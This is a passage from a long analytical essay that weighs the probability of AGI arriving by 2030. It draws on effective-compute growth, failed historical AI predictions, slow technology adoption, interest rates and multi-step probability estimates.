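There are also signs of faster gains in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict text from the company's own codebase before any further training. Since early 2026, the models' error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't translate directly into effective compute. Growth in a broader index of the models' capabilities sped up much less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's essay.

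### Spreading the probability over effective compute

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that it makes more sense to spread the probability of AGI over orders of magnitude of effective compute than over decades. For an illustration, suppose that AGI is certain to arrive somewhere in the next R orders of magnitude and that each is equally likely. Then:

P(AGI by the end of 2030) = orders of magnitude gained by then / R

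A sixfold gain each year for four years is a factor of 6⁴, or about 1,300, which is 3.1 orders of magnitude. The probability is 31% if R is 10, 21% if R is 15, and 12% if R is 25. The middle value is roughly justified because 15 orders of magnitude above 10²⁶ is 10⁴¹, the evolution anchor. An R of 10 would suit someone who thinks engineers can do much better than evolution, and an R of 25 would suit someone who fears they may do much worse.

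These figures leave out growth in physical computing. With it included, the total by the end of 2030 is 5.5 orders of magnitude if physical computing grows fourfold a year, and 3.8 if it grows 1.5-fold a year.

| Yearly growth | Orders of magnitude by end of 2030 | R = 10 | R = 15 | R = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 1.1 | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| Algorithms 3-fold (*International AI Safety Report*) | 1.9 | 19% | 13% | 8% |
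| Algorithms 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 3.1 | 31% | 21% | 12% |
| Algorithms 6-fold, computing 1.5-fold | 3.8 | 38% | 25% | 15% |
| Algorithms 6-fold, computing 4-fold | 5.5 | 55% | 37% | 22% |

The bottom two rows imply that algorithms account for 82% and 56% of the growth in effective compute. These shares agree well with Kaplan's account and with *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay that attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to algorithms.

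More measurement could narrow the differences between the rows, but measuring today's systems can't determine R. The bottom row gives a 100% probability of AGI by 2030 if R is 5, and 5.5% if R is 100. Leaving a 20% chance that AGI lies beyond the range, as Davidson did, multiplies every figure by 0.8. The table shows that an apparently modest assumption, such as evolution's total being enough, leads to a substantial probability at present rates of growth, but it doesn't establish that the probability is 20% or 30%.

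These figures are much higher than the 2% or 3% from Davidson's combination. The illustration counts algorithms, gives no weight to calendar time, and assumes that AGI lies within a fixed distance, whereas Davidson's formula has no such endpoint.

### Why growth may slow around 2030

Effective compute can't keep growing this fast for long. Aschenbrenner and Todd both argue that several sources of growth will run short at about the same time.

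Money is the simplest limit on this growth. Aschenbrenner projected that the largest computing cluster would cost billions of dollars in 2024, hundreds of billions in 2028 and over a trillion around 2030. Spending can rise quickly while AI takes a small share of the economy, but after that it can grow little faster than the economy itself, at perhaps 2% a year. His trillion-dollar cluster would also use about 100 gigawatts of power, more than a fifth of US electricity production, and chipmakers would need perhaps a trillion dollars of new factories and equipment. Chipmakers have made large gains by designing chips for AI and using less precise arithmetic, but they can make most of those changes only once. According to Todd, the best chips have improved by about 35% a year, far less than the growth in AI computing. The research workforce can't keep multiplying once a large share of the world's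 technical talent works on AI, and by then researchers will have found many of the easier ideas.

Todd concluded that the world will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly. He expected the current drivers to last until 2028 and perhaps 2032. Aschenbrenner did not give a probability, but he thought the most likely year for AGI was in the late 2020s, even for someone whose median estimate is later.

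Suppose, for example, that the probability of AGI is spread evenly over 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If algorithms improve sixfold and computing grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows by 1.4 orders of magnitude a year. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, its chance of arriving that year is about 13%. Suppose that in 2031 chips improve by 35% a year, spending grows by 2% and algorithms become only twice as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows by only 0.44 orders of magnitude a year, and the chance for 2031, if there is still no AGI, is under 5%. A real slowdown would be more gradual but would have the same effect. Someone who gives this decade a high probability because of fast growth should therefore expect a long wait if the decade ends without AGI.

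Kaplan's disclosure makes it harder to predict when limits on money and power will slow progress. At the LessWrong commenter's price, 10²⁶ operations cost less than $70 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of the clusters in Aschenbrenner's projection. Companies could therefore still make a single training run a hundred times larger before running out of money. But they use most of their computing for other work. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay among the leaders without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. If so, the limits will slow progress mostly by reducing the number of experiments researchers can run.

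Growth could also slow earlier by choice. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety. Six weeks is only about 3% of the remaining four years, but longer pauses, or pauses by every company, would reduce all the figures in the table.

### Is computing the right thing to count?

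The sceptic in the LessWrong exchange saw no good reason to expect a much better approach within five or ten years if language models fail. Neuroscience is an old field, and its researchers still haven't found the brain's core method of learning, if it has one. If AGI depends on an idea of this kind, extra computing helps only to the extent that it helps people find it.

Fast growth in computing and research probably raises the probability somewhat. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Doubling computing alone speeds up progress by 37%, and doubling both doubles the rate of progress. Labour can include work by AI systems, which could make research grow much faster than the 11% a year in Davidson's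 calculation. However, a prior that includes this work already draws on evidence about current systems.

Adding the gains from algorithms to those from hardware also assumes they are independent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. With such methods, some of the apparent gains from algorithms would come from more computing, and a slowdown in hardware would slow those gains too.

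Past growth is also evidence. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and the end of 2026, physical computing rose from 3 × 10²³ to about 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, effective compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude without producing AGI. A forecaster in 2020 who spread her probability evenly over the next 10 orders of magnitude would have given AGI a 72% chance of arriving by now, while one who spread it over 25 would have given it 29%. The absence of AGI favours the wider range by about 2.5 to 1.

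She also can't simply restart the range of 10 orders of magnitude from today, because that would move her upper limit from 10 orders above GPT-3 to 17, and she would need a reason for moving it. If she keeps the old limit, she has fewer than three orders left and must expect AGI before 2031 even if only algorithms improve. Both choices look bad, which is a good reason to doubt any short range with a firm upper limit. A wide range, or Davidson's formula with no endpoint, avoids the problem but gives lower probabilities.

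Cotra's forecasts show how growth can concentrate the probability in a few years, which may then pass without transformative AI. In 2022 she gave about a 10% chance to transformative AI by 2026, another 5% by 2030 and a further 20% by 2036. One reader found the dip between 2026 and 2030 odd, but another replied that it could make sense if the fastest growth in computing ended before 2026. If 2026 ends without transformative AI, her figures imply a 5% to 6% chance for the following four years.

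These objections justify large discounts, but they don't easily bring the probability close to zero. The lowest figure in the table of yearly growth rates is 4%. Someone might accept that as the right probability if effective compute determines when AGI arrives. To keep their overall probability below 1 in 1,000, they would have to be about 98% sure that effective compute doesn't determine it.

How sure anyone can be depends partly on how well scaling has worked so far. Davidson's imaginary forecaster, isolated since 1956, would have no particular reason to measure progress by computing operations rather than by years or researchers. People began to take computing seriously as a measure because larger training runs kept producing better AI systems. A forecaster who puts most of her weight on computing for this reason has already used part of that record as evidence.

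## Do failed predictions and slow economic change count against AGI this decade?

Growth in computing and research raises the starting probability of AGI this decade, but sceptics cite historical evidence for lowering it. AI researchers have wrongly predicted human-level machines before. Powerful technologies have usually taken decades to change the economy, and output per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for over a century. Investors, who have money at stake, also don't seem to expect an economic upheaval.

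### Predictions that failed

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date the sentence to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) recounts that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", conceded at the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop that "AI was harder than we thought".

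Minsky may never have made the most extreme of the famous predictions. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many old predictions against the original texts for Open Philanthropy, found that Minsky had vehemently denied saying this. The article also misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the moon for months.

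Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is larger in other work. Simon explicitly distinguished what machines would be able to do from what it would be profitable to have them do. Taken literally, his prediction was about what machines would be able to do by 1980, and it was wrong.

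In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be designing better machines and transforming science by 1978. In 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his first date.

Others in the field were less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, the only one of the three forecasts that could still be right.

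Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The experts often disagreed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. This gives some support to the joke that AI is always twenty years off, which is convenient for predictors because their work sounds relevant but nobody can check the prediction soon. The study found little support for another popular theory, that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 22% of the predictions it could test fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

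Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and their predicted dates had been about as far ahead as those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that newer predictions may well contain the same errors, and that any predicted date needs much more uncertainty around it. They had expected experts to do poorly, because experts do best at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and people predicting AGI have never had such feedback.

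The collection has limits as a reference class. Until AGI exists, every prediction of its arrival whose date has passed will have failed, so a perfect record of failure was inevitable. The sample is also skewed, since Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts by individuals came from the earliest AI scientists, one close group of 1990s futurists, or a series of interviews by one person in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts (2015) recorded the predictions differently, noting separately when each person thought AI would still be unlikely and when it would become likely, and warned that either method could mislead. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 today is also looking only four years ahead, so the joke that AGI is always twenty years away doesn't apply.

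### What false alarms show

This record shows that AI researchers have been bad at dating AGI. It doesn't follow that AGI is far away.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 2% probability that AGI will arrive in the next four years, then hears prominent researchers say it is only a few years off. She thinks they would be 95% likely to say this if AGI really were that close. How much she should raise her probability depends on how often researchers make the same claim when AGI is far away.

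| Chance of an alarm when AGI is far away | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | 2.1% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 4.6% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 16% |

If false alarms are very common, a new alarm is almost no evidence, so her estimate stays at about 2%. It would fall below that only if researchers raised alarms more often when AGI is far away than when it is close.

A forecaster can learn little from the old mistakes about how far away AGI still is. Simon would presumably have made the same prediction in 1960 whether AGI was going to arrive in 2030 or 2130. It matters that AGI hadn't arrived by 1980, but anyone who has counted 71 years of failure has already included that.

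The middle row is probably closest to the history. Muehlhauser puts the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The search behind his collection found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The 1980s boom was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated specialists' decisions in narrow fields. On this reading, researchers raised the alarm for roughly a third of the field's first 55 years. But someone who uses this row can't also count AI's recent abilities in full, because they are part of why researchers are raising the alarm now.

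Some of the first AI researchers wrongly believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intellect. By 1982 a writer in *Fortune* was calling this kind of mistake the "first-step fallacy", which means treating success with a simple system as the first step towards an intelligent machine. Anyone who infers AGI from success at mathematics or programming has to explain why they aren't making the same mistake.

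The early sceptics who now look wise had examined the technology. Muehlhauser read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI and judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that tasks like recognising patterns might need a new kind of computer, in which large groups of components perform a function together, which fairly describes the neural networks behind today's AI. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have shared the optimists' hopes after fewer than 15 hours of study, spent mostly with them, but would probably have agreed with Shannon after more than 40. These cases support studying the evidence more than they support a low prior.

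Sceptical judgements have been wrong too. The journalist Dylan Matthews knew several people who staked their careers on AI, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews admits he thought this was a pretty bad bet. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala took the age of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as a hint that nobody was about to prove it. It was proved in November 2026, with the help of AI. At the yearly rate of 1 in 170 for open conjectures, the chance of a proof in those fourteen years was about 8%. Their inference was reasonable, but it couldn't justify ignoring the possibility of a proof.

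### Technologies that spread slowly

The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't get most of their power from electricity until about 1920. Owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work before electric motors paid off. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will also take decades to transform the economy. They treat the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations as separate processes, each with its own speed limits.

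Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that making a product available is different from getting people to use it well. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

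These are good reasons to expect slow economic change, but the strict definition of AGI is about ability. An AI could match the best oncologists before hospitals had settled who was liable for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. Since their view fits both fast and slow progress in ability, it can't be strong evidence for either.

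The two have kept to this position. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, said they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, but people and organisations to hold back the pace of social change. However, the guide concedes that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise defends the framework unless there is a discontinuity of this kind, though he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

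*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe already contains AGI. It says Narayanan has described company bosses leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI advisers. A system that could do this well would need something close to a human's general intelligence, even if it could never legally sign a contract. Narayanan and Kapoor have also predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. That prediction is also compatible with AGI under the strict definition, which only requires a system to match the best experts.

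Slow adoption matters much more for definitions of AGI that require economic use. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for the full automation of labour is 69 years later than the median for machines that outperform people at every task. The gap is partly an artefact of how people answer such questions, as the automation date had moved 48 years closer since the previous survey. Even so, the automation date is not a forecast of when expert-level AGI will arrive.

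Slow adoption could delay the ability itself. If AI can learn to manage a hospital only from experience in hospitals, then hospitals that are slow to adopt it will delay its learning. How much this matters depends on whether simulations, written records and general reasoning can replace such experience.

### A century of steady growth

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them raised the long-run rate. Someone who predicted 2% growth at the start of each decade would have done better than nearly anyone who expected a new technology to speed up growth. This is a strong reason to doubt any forecast in which the economy suddenly grows by 20% or 30% a year, and it is partly why Karnofsky was sceptical of very early dates.

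Over a longer period, growth looks much less steady. According to rough estimates that the economist Robin Hanson has used, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunter-gatherer era, every thousand years or so in the farming era, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Someone in 1700 who extrapolated from the previous thousand years would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution.

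These two accelerations can serve as a reference class, but the estimate depends on whether we count in years or in doublings of the economy. Two accelerations in 10,000 years is one every 5,000 years, which gives a 0.08% chance of another in any four years. The economy doubled about ten times under farming before industry took over, which suggests a one in ten chance of an acceleration per doubling. At 3% growth, the world economy goes through about a sixth of a doubling in four years, which gives a 1.7% chance. The second estimate is about twenty times the first, although both come from the same few facts.

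A common explanation for the long acceleration is that more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. In 2020 David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve with this feedback to estimates of world output over 12,000 years. The median date at which it projected infinite output was 2047. Since nothing can grow without limit, Roodman took this as a sign that growth can be unstable. The figures for ancient economies are mostly guesswork. Since the 1970s the world economy has also grown more slowly than such a curve implies, partly because richer families have fewer children.

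AI could restore the feedback if money could buy more artificial researchers who helped produce more money. But that requires AI that can do research, which is much of what the forecast was supposed to establish. The long history therefore removes an objection to dramatic change but gives no reason to expect it by 2030.

Economic growth is also only indirect evidence about AGI. Someone confident that the economy won't take off before 2035 can infer that AGI won't arrive by 2030 only if she thinks AGI would cause a take-off within five years. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is a good reason to think it might not. A sceptic who accepts that argument and expects AGI to change little at first can't also treat the lack of change as proof that AGI isn't coming.

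### What interest rates imply

In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI soon. Their argument works whether people think such AI would make them rich or kill them. If you expect to be much richer in ten years, you have less reason to save now, and the same is true if you expect to be dead. Lenders would then demand more interest and borrowers would be willing to pay it. A standard model in economics expresses this as:

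r = ρ + h + γg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly risk of human extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, h at 0, γ at 1 and g at 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish supported the link with data from many countries, in which real rates tended to be higher where growth was later faster.

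Real interest rates have been far below 31%. Inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds paid about 1.5% above inflation in January 2023 and about 2% for much of 2025. Investors in general were clearly not certain that AGI would transform the world within ten years.

It is much harder to rule out a 10% chance. Suppose a bond pays out in T years, and investors see a probability q that the money will then be almost worthless to them, because they will be either very rich or dead. They will pay a fraction q less for the bond, which raises its yearly interest rate by about:

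−ln(1 − q) / T

A 50% chance adds about 7 percentage points to the interest rate on a ten-year bond, and a 10% chance adds only about 1. Central banks, government borrowing and changes in people's desire to save can all move rates by 1 point. Even if AI caused the entire half-point rise between early 2023 and 2025, that rise would imply a probability of only about 5%.

Investment in AI makes interest rates harder to interpret. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent well over $300 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres. Spending on this scale can push rates up even if no one expects AGI, because the companies compete with other borrowers for the same savings.

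Critics of the argument also doubt that bond prices contain much information about AGI. The institutions that trade the most bonds mostly have no view on it, and the few investors who do may not have enough money to move the market. An investor who expects AGI might also save more, because shares could be her only source of income once AI has taken her job, and the extra saving would push interest rates down. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish can reply that anyone who foresaw AGI could make money well before it arrived, as soon as other investors came to expect it too. That incentive is real, but investors do miss things. American shares reached a record high on 19 February 2020, weeks after China had locked down Wuhan to contain Covid-19.

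Low rates should therefore reduce the probability of AGI this decade somewhat. If such rates have a 95% chance of occurring when AGI is far away and a 70% chance when it is near, the likelihood ratio is about 0.74. A forecaster who started at 2% would go down to 1.5%, and one who started at 20% would go down to about 16%.

### Choosing between reference classes

AGI this decade is a prediction made by excited AI researchers and a goal pursued by a large, fast-growing industry. It would also be a new technology, and others have taken decades to spread. It might even change how economies grow, which has happened twice before. Each of these reference classes gives a different probability, and the statistics don't determine which one to use.

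Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In the nineteenth century, John Venn noted that any person belongs to countless groups with different death rates. Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This works well for life insurance, but the narrowest class that contains AGI has no completed cases. Alan Hájek, one of Davidson's reviewers, has argued that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, so calling an estimate a personal judgement does not avoid it.

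Forecasters can at least say which method they are using. Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that people should stop saying "outside view", because the term had come to cover everything from reference classes to trends to trust in experts, and it gave all of them undeserved authority. The evidence for reference classes comes mainly from fields such as construction, where planners can look up the costs and delays of many similar projects. That evidence doesn't show that a loose analogy with electricity is better than studying AI.

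Research supports using several methods. In a 1989 review of about two hundred studies, Robert Clemen found that combining forecasts usually improved accuracy, and that simple averages often did as well as more complicated methods. In Philip Tetlock's large forecasting tournaments, the best forecasters tended to look at a problem from several angles and adjust their forecasts often. Sarma and colleagues advise people who monitor AI to compare many imperfect signals instead of relying on one.

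But even the method of averaging matters when the numbers are this far apart. Take four estimates for 2027 to 2030, treating a new economic acceleration as a rough stand-in for AGI:

| Reference class or method | Probability |
|---|---|
| Economic accelerations, counted by years | 0.08% |
| Years of AI research, first-trial probability of 1/300 | 1.1% |
| Economic accelerations, counted by doublings | 1.7% |
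| Effective compute, sixfold yearly gains spread over 15 orders of magnitude | 21% |

The ordinary average of the four probabilities is 6%. The geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer for combining different people's judgements, gives 1.4%. The ordinary average is more suitable here if a forecaster thinks one of the four methods is right but doesn't know which, because she then has to weight each probability by the chance that its method is right. Equal weights are only a starting point, and someone who finds the range of 15 orders of magnitude arbitrary should give the last row less weight.

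Averaging also works best when the methods have different errors, and the sceptical evidence overlaps a good deal. Failed predictions, 71 years without AGI and a century of steady growth all partly reflect the fact that no machine has yet replaced human thinkers. A forecaster who halved her odds of AGI this decade for each of the three would divide them by eight, mostly by counting that same fact three times.

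## Does AGI need too many separate advances to arrive this decade?

A sceptic can also argue for a low probability without relying on history, by listing the things that must all happen before AGI can arrive, estimating the chance of each, and multiplying. The product can be tiny even if each item looks fairly likely.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The best-known calculation of this kind is by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. Ari Allyn-Feuer was then a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote it for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Each of their estimates assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

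| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
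| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The lowest figure, 16%, comes mainly from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and that hardware would improve by at most two orders of magnitude in 15 years.

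Their standard requires much more than expert-level AGI. The contest was about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and they took this to mean AI already at work throughout the economy by 2043, including in physical jobs. By that standard, an AI that outperformed every scientist alive but cost $1,000 an hour would not count. Sanders wrote afterwards that AGI by 2043 was "much, much" more likely than transformative AGI by then.

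### Which steps does expert-level AGI need?

Expert-level AGI doesn't have to be cheap, control robots or run in billions of copies, so the third, fourth and fifth steps can be left out. The learning step should stay, because an AI can't match the best people at jobs it hasn't learned, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that learning a job like running a company might take an AI years of real experience. Multiplying the probabilities of the first two steps and the five about disruption gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.377, or about 9%.

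Even 9% may be too low on their own assumptions, because they expected some of the disruption to come after AGI. They argued, for example, that Russia might go to war if the United States invented AGI and threatened its exports and military standing. Such a war could delay cheap robots, but it would start too late to prevent AGI. Leaving out all disruption gives 24%.

These figures are for 2043. If the yearly chance were constant from 2023, they would imply a 2% to 5% chance for 2027 to 2030. Sanders would go lower, since he expected the yearly chance to start small and rise. Still, the calculation known for its 0.4% estimate gives a few per cent with the looser standard and nearer date.

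Events since 2023 have made some of the steps look easier. The cost step depends on an estimate for the brain that is at least 100,000 times the 10¹⁵ behind Cotra's lifetime anchor. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that her anchors fit AI's progress since 2020 well, and adds that "even 2043 now feels on the late side" as a median date for AGI. Sanders accepted that lowering his brain estimate by a factor of 10 or 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. As for chips, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, so it more than triples each year.

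But those are two of the steps that expert-level AGI doesn't need. The evidence is more mixed on learning, which it does need, because the leading models of late 2026 still can't learn a job by doing it.

### When multiplying misleads

Multiplying probabilities is valid as long as each one takes the earlier successes into account. People often forget to make this adjustment when the steps have a common cause.

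Suppose AGI needs five advances and each has a 60% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 7.8%. Now suppose they all depend on how well AI research goes. Research is equally likely to go well, which gives each advance a 90% chance, or badly, which gives each a 30% chance. Each advance still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now 30%. Each success makes it more likely that research is going well, so the chances to multiply are 60% for the first advance, then 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%. If AGI needs ten advances, the chance of all ten is 17%, compared with 0.6% if they are independent.

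Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this mistake. Their 46% for chips and power assumes a world on course for transformative AGI, in which companies build factories and power plants far faster than they do today. Their estimate would otherwise have been much lower. They also increased their estimates of the risks of war and regulation for such a world. One critic replied that they hadn't applied this assumption consistently. Much of their 30% risk from war came from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which made nearly all the most advanced AI chips, but an earlier step had already assumed a massive expansion of chip production. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and said that they might have relied too much on where factories are today.

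Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, objected to treating the steps as separate requirements, because better algorithms can make up for scarce chips and a more intelligent AI can manage with worse robots. He compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring every one of them to be above average. That gives a chance of 1 in 32, when the sum's actual chance is 1 in 2.

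Sanders answered that the estimates already allowed for some of this. The 70% for war, for instance, was the chance that no war would delay transformative AGI beyond 2043, and he thought most wars wouldn't. He and Christiano agreed that their main disagreement was about how much AI would speed up AI research. Christiano expected automated research to bring AGI much closer. Sanders thought that automating half the work at OpenAI, which then had about 400 employees, would be like having 800 employees who were still short of computing power. Ryan Greenblatt's formula for research progress partly supports Sanders's intuition, since it implies that doubling labour without adding computing power would speed progress up by only 46%. But it also implies that a hundredfold increase in labour would make progress about 13 times as fast.

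A list of necessary steps can also leave out lucky events. The critic who raised the point about Taiwan suggested three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive AGI that makes key discoveries, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world back on course, the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it rises to about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such events gives much higher numbers and said it was "very reasonable to do so". The 5% figures were only illustrative, but they show that an estimate of 0.4% is extremely sensitive to omissions.

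### Why long lists give small numbers

People are reluctant to give any uncertain step a very high probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% will, after multiplying, get at most 11% for ten steps and 1.2% for twenty. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that a motivated sceptic can therefore make nearly anything look improbable by adding steps.

Its main example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, an election forecaster who gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump roughly even odds of passing each. But if Trump passed the first four, he was clearly a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances in the last two should have been much better than even. Trump also never faced the sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, because he had already won enough delegates.

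Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, partly defended the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the Arbital entry, had attacked Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman agreed that people can misuse the method, but pointed out that businesses routinely use it to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and that it works well enough for them. He wanted more examples before concluding that it usually misleads. But businesses can measure how many visitors pass each step, while nobody has measured how often researchers invent the algorithms for AGI.

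People can also make the opposite mistake. In a 1974 passage quoted by the blog Farnam Street, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, because they start from the chance of a single step and adjust too little for the others. That is a good reason to write the steps down, particularly for someone with only a vague feeling that AGI is near. But someone who lists ten separate routes to AGI, gives each a 20% chance and treats them as independent will get an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, and that estimate is no more trustworthy than the 0.4%.

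### When nobody knows how many steps remain

In a study for Open Philanthropy, Davidson tested what happens if AGI needs several separate, unspecified achievements. His simple model treats AGI as a single achievement. The multi-part version gives each achievement its own unknown yearly chance of success, independent of the others, and AGI arrives when the last one is complete. He set these chances so that AGI within the first 100 years was as likely as in the simple model, because he had already allowed for AGI's many parts when he chose his first-trial probability.

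This table uses a first-trial probability of 1/300. The middle column has Davidson's own results, and the others apply his model to different dates.

| Number of parts | First ten years of research | 2021 to 2036 | 2027 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 100 | about 2 in a million | 6.9% | 1.8% |

Requiring more parts makes early success far less likely, which is realistic. But the total probability of success in the first century stays the same, so more of it falls in the later decades. Davidson also simulated a version in which researchers must complete the steps in order. Early success is even less likely in this version, and with ten steps, its yearly chance of success takes about 50 years to overtake the simple model's. After that, the two yearly chances stay within a factor of about two of each other.

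A hundred requirements don't make AGI this decade less likely, because Davidson's forecaster knows only that at least one part is missing. In the two-part version, any part that is still missing has a 2.3% chance of completion between 2027 and 2030. If she learned that exactly one was missing, her probability of AGI would be 2.3%. If she learned that both were missing, it would be about 0.05%. She doesn't know which is true, so her probability falls between the two, at 1.4%.

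A sceptic could get a very low probability of AGI this decade by assuming that several independent parts are still missing. Davidson kept that assumption out of his prior because it requires a judgement about the state of AI research. A sceptic could also assume from the outset that AGI has so many hard parts that a century of work had almost no chance of completing them. Davidson thinks this assumption deserves some weight, but that being confident of it would be unreasonable.

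### Are important ideas still missing?

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that several parts are probably missing. His opponent, Abram Demski, began by giving about a 50% chance that AI would be improving itself rapidly and without limit by 2029. Both men work on AI safety, and they were discussing AI at least as powerful as expert-level AGI.

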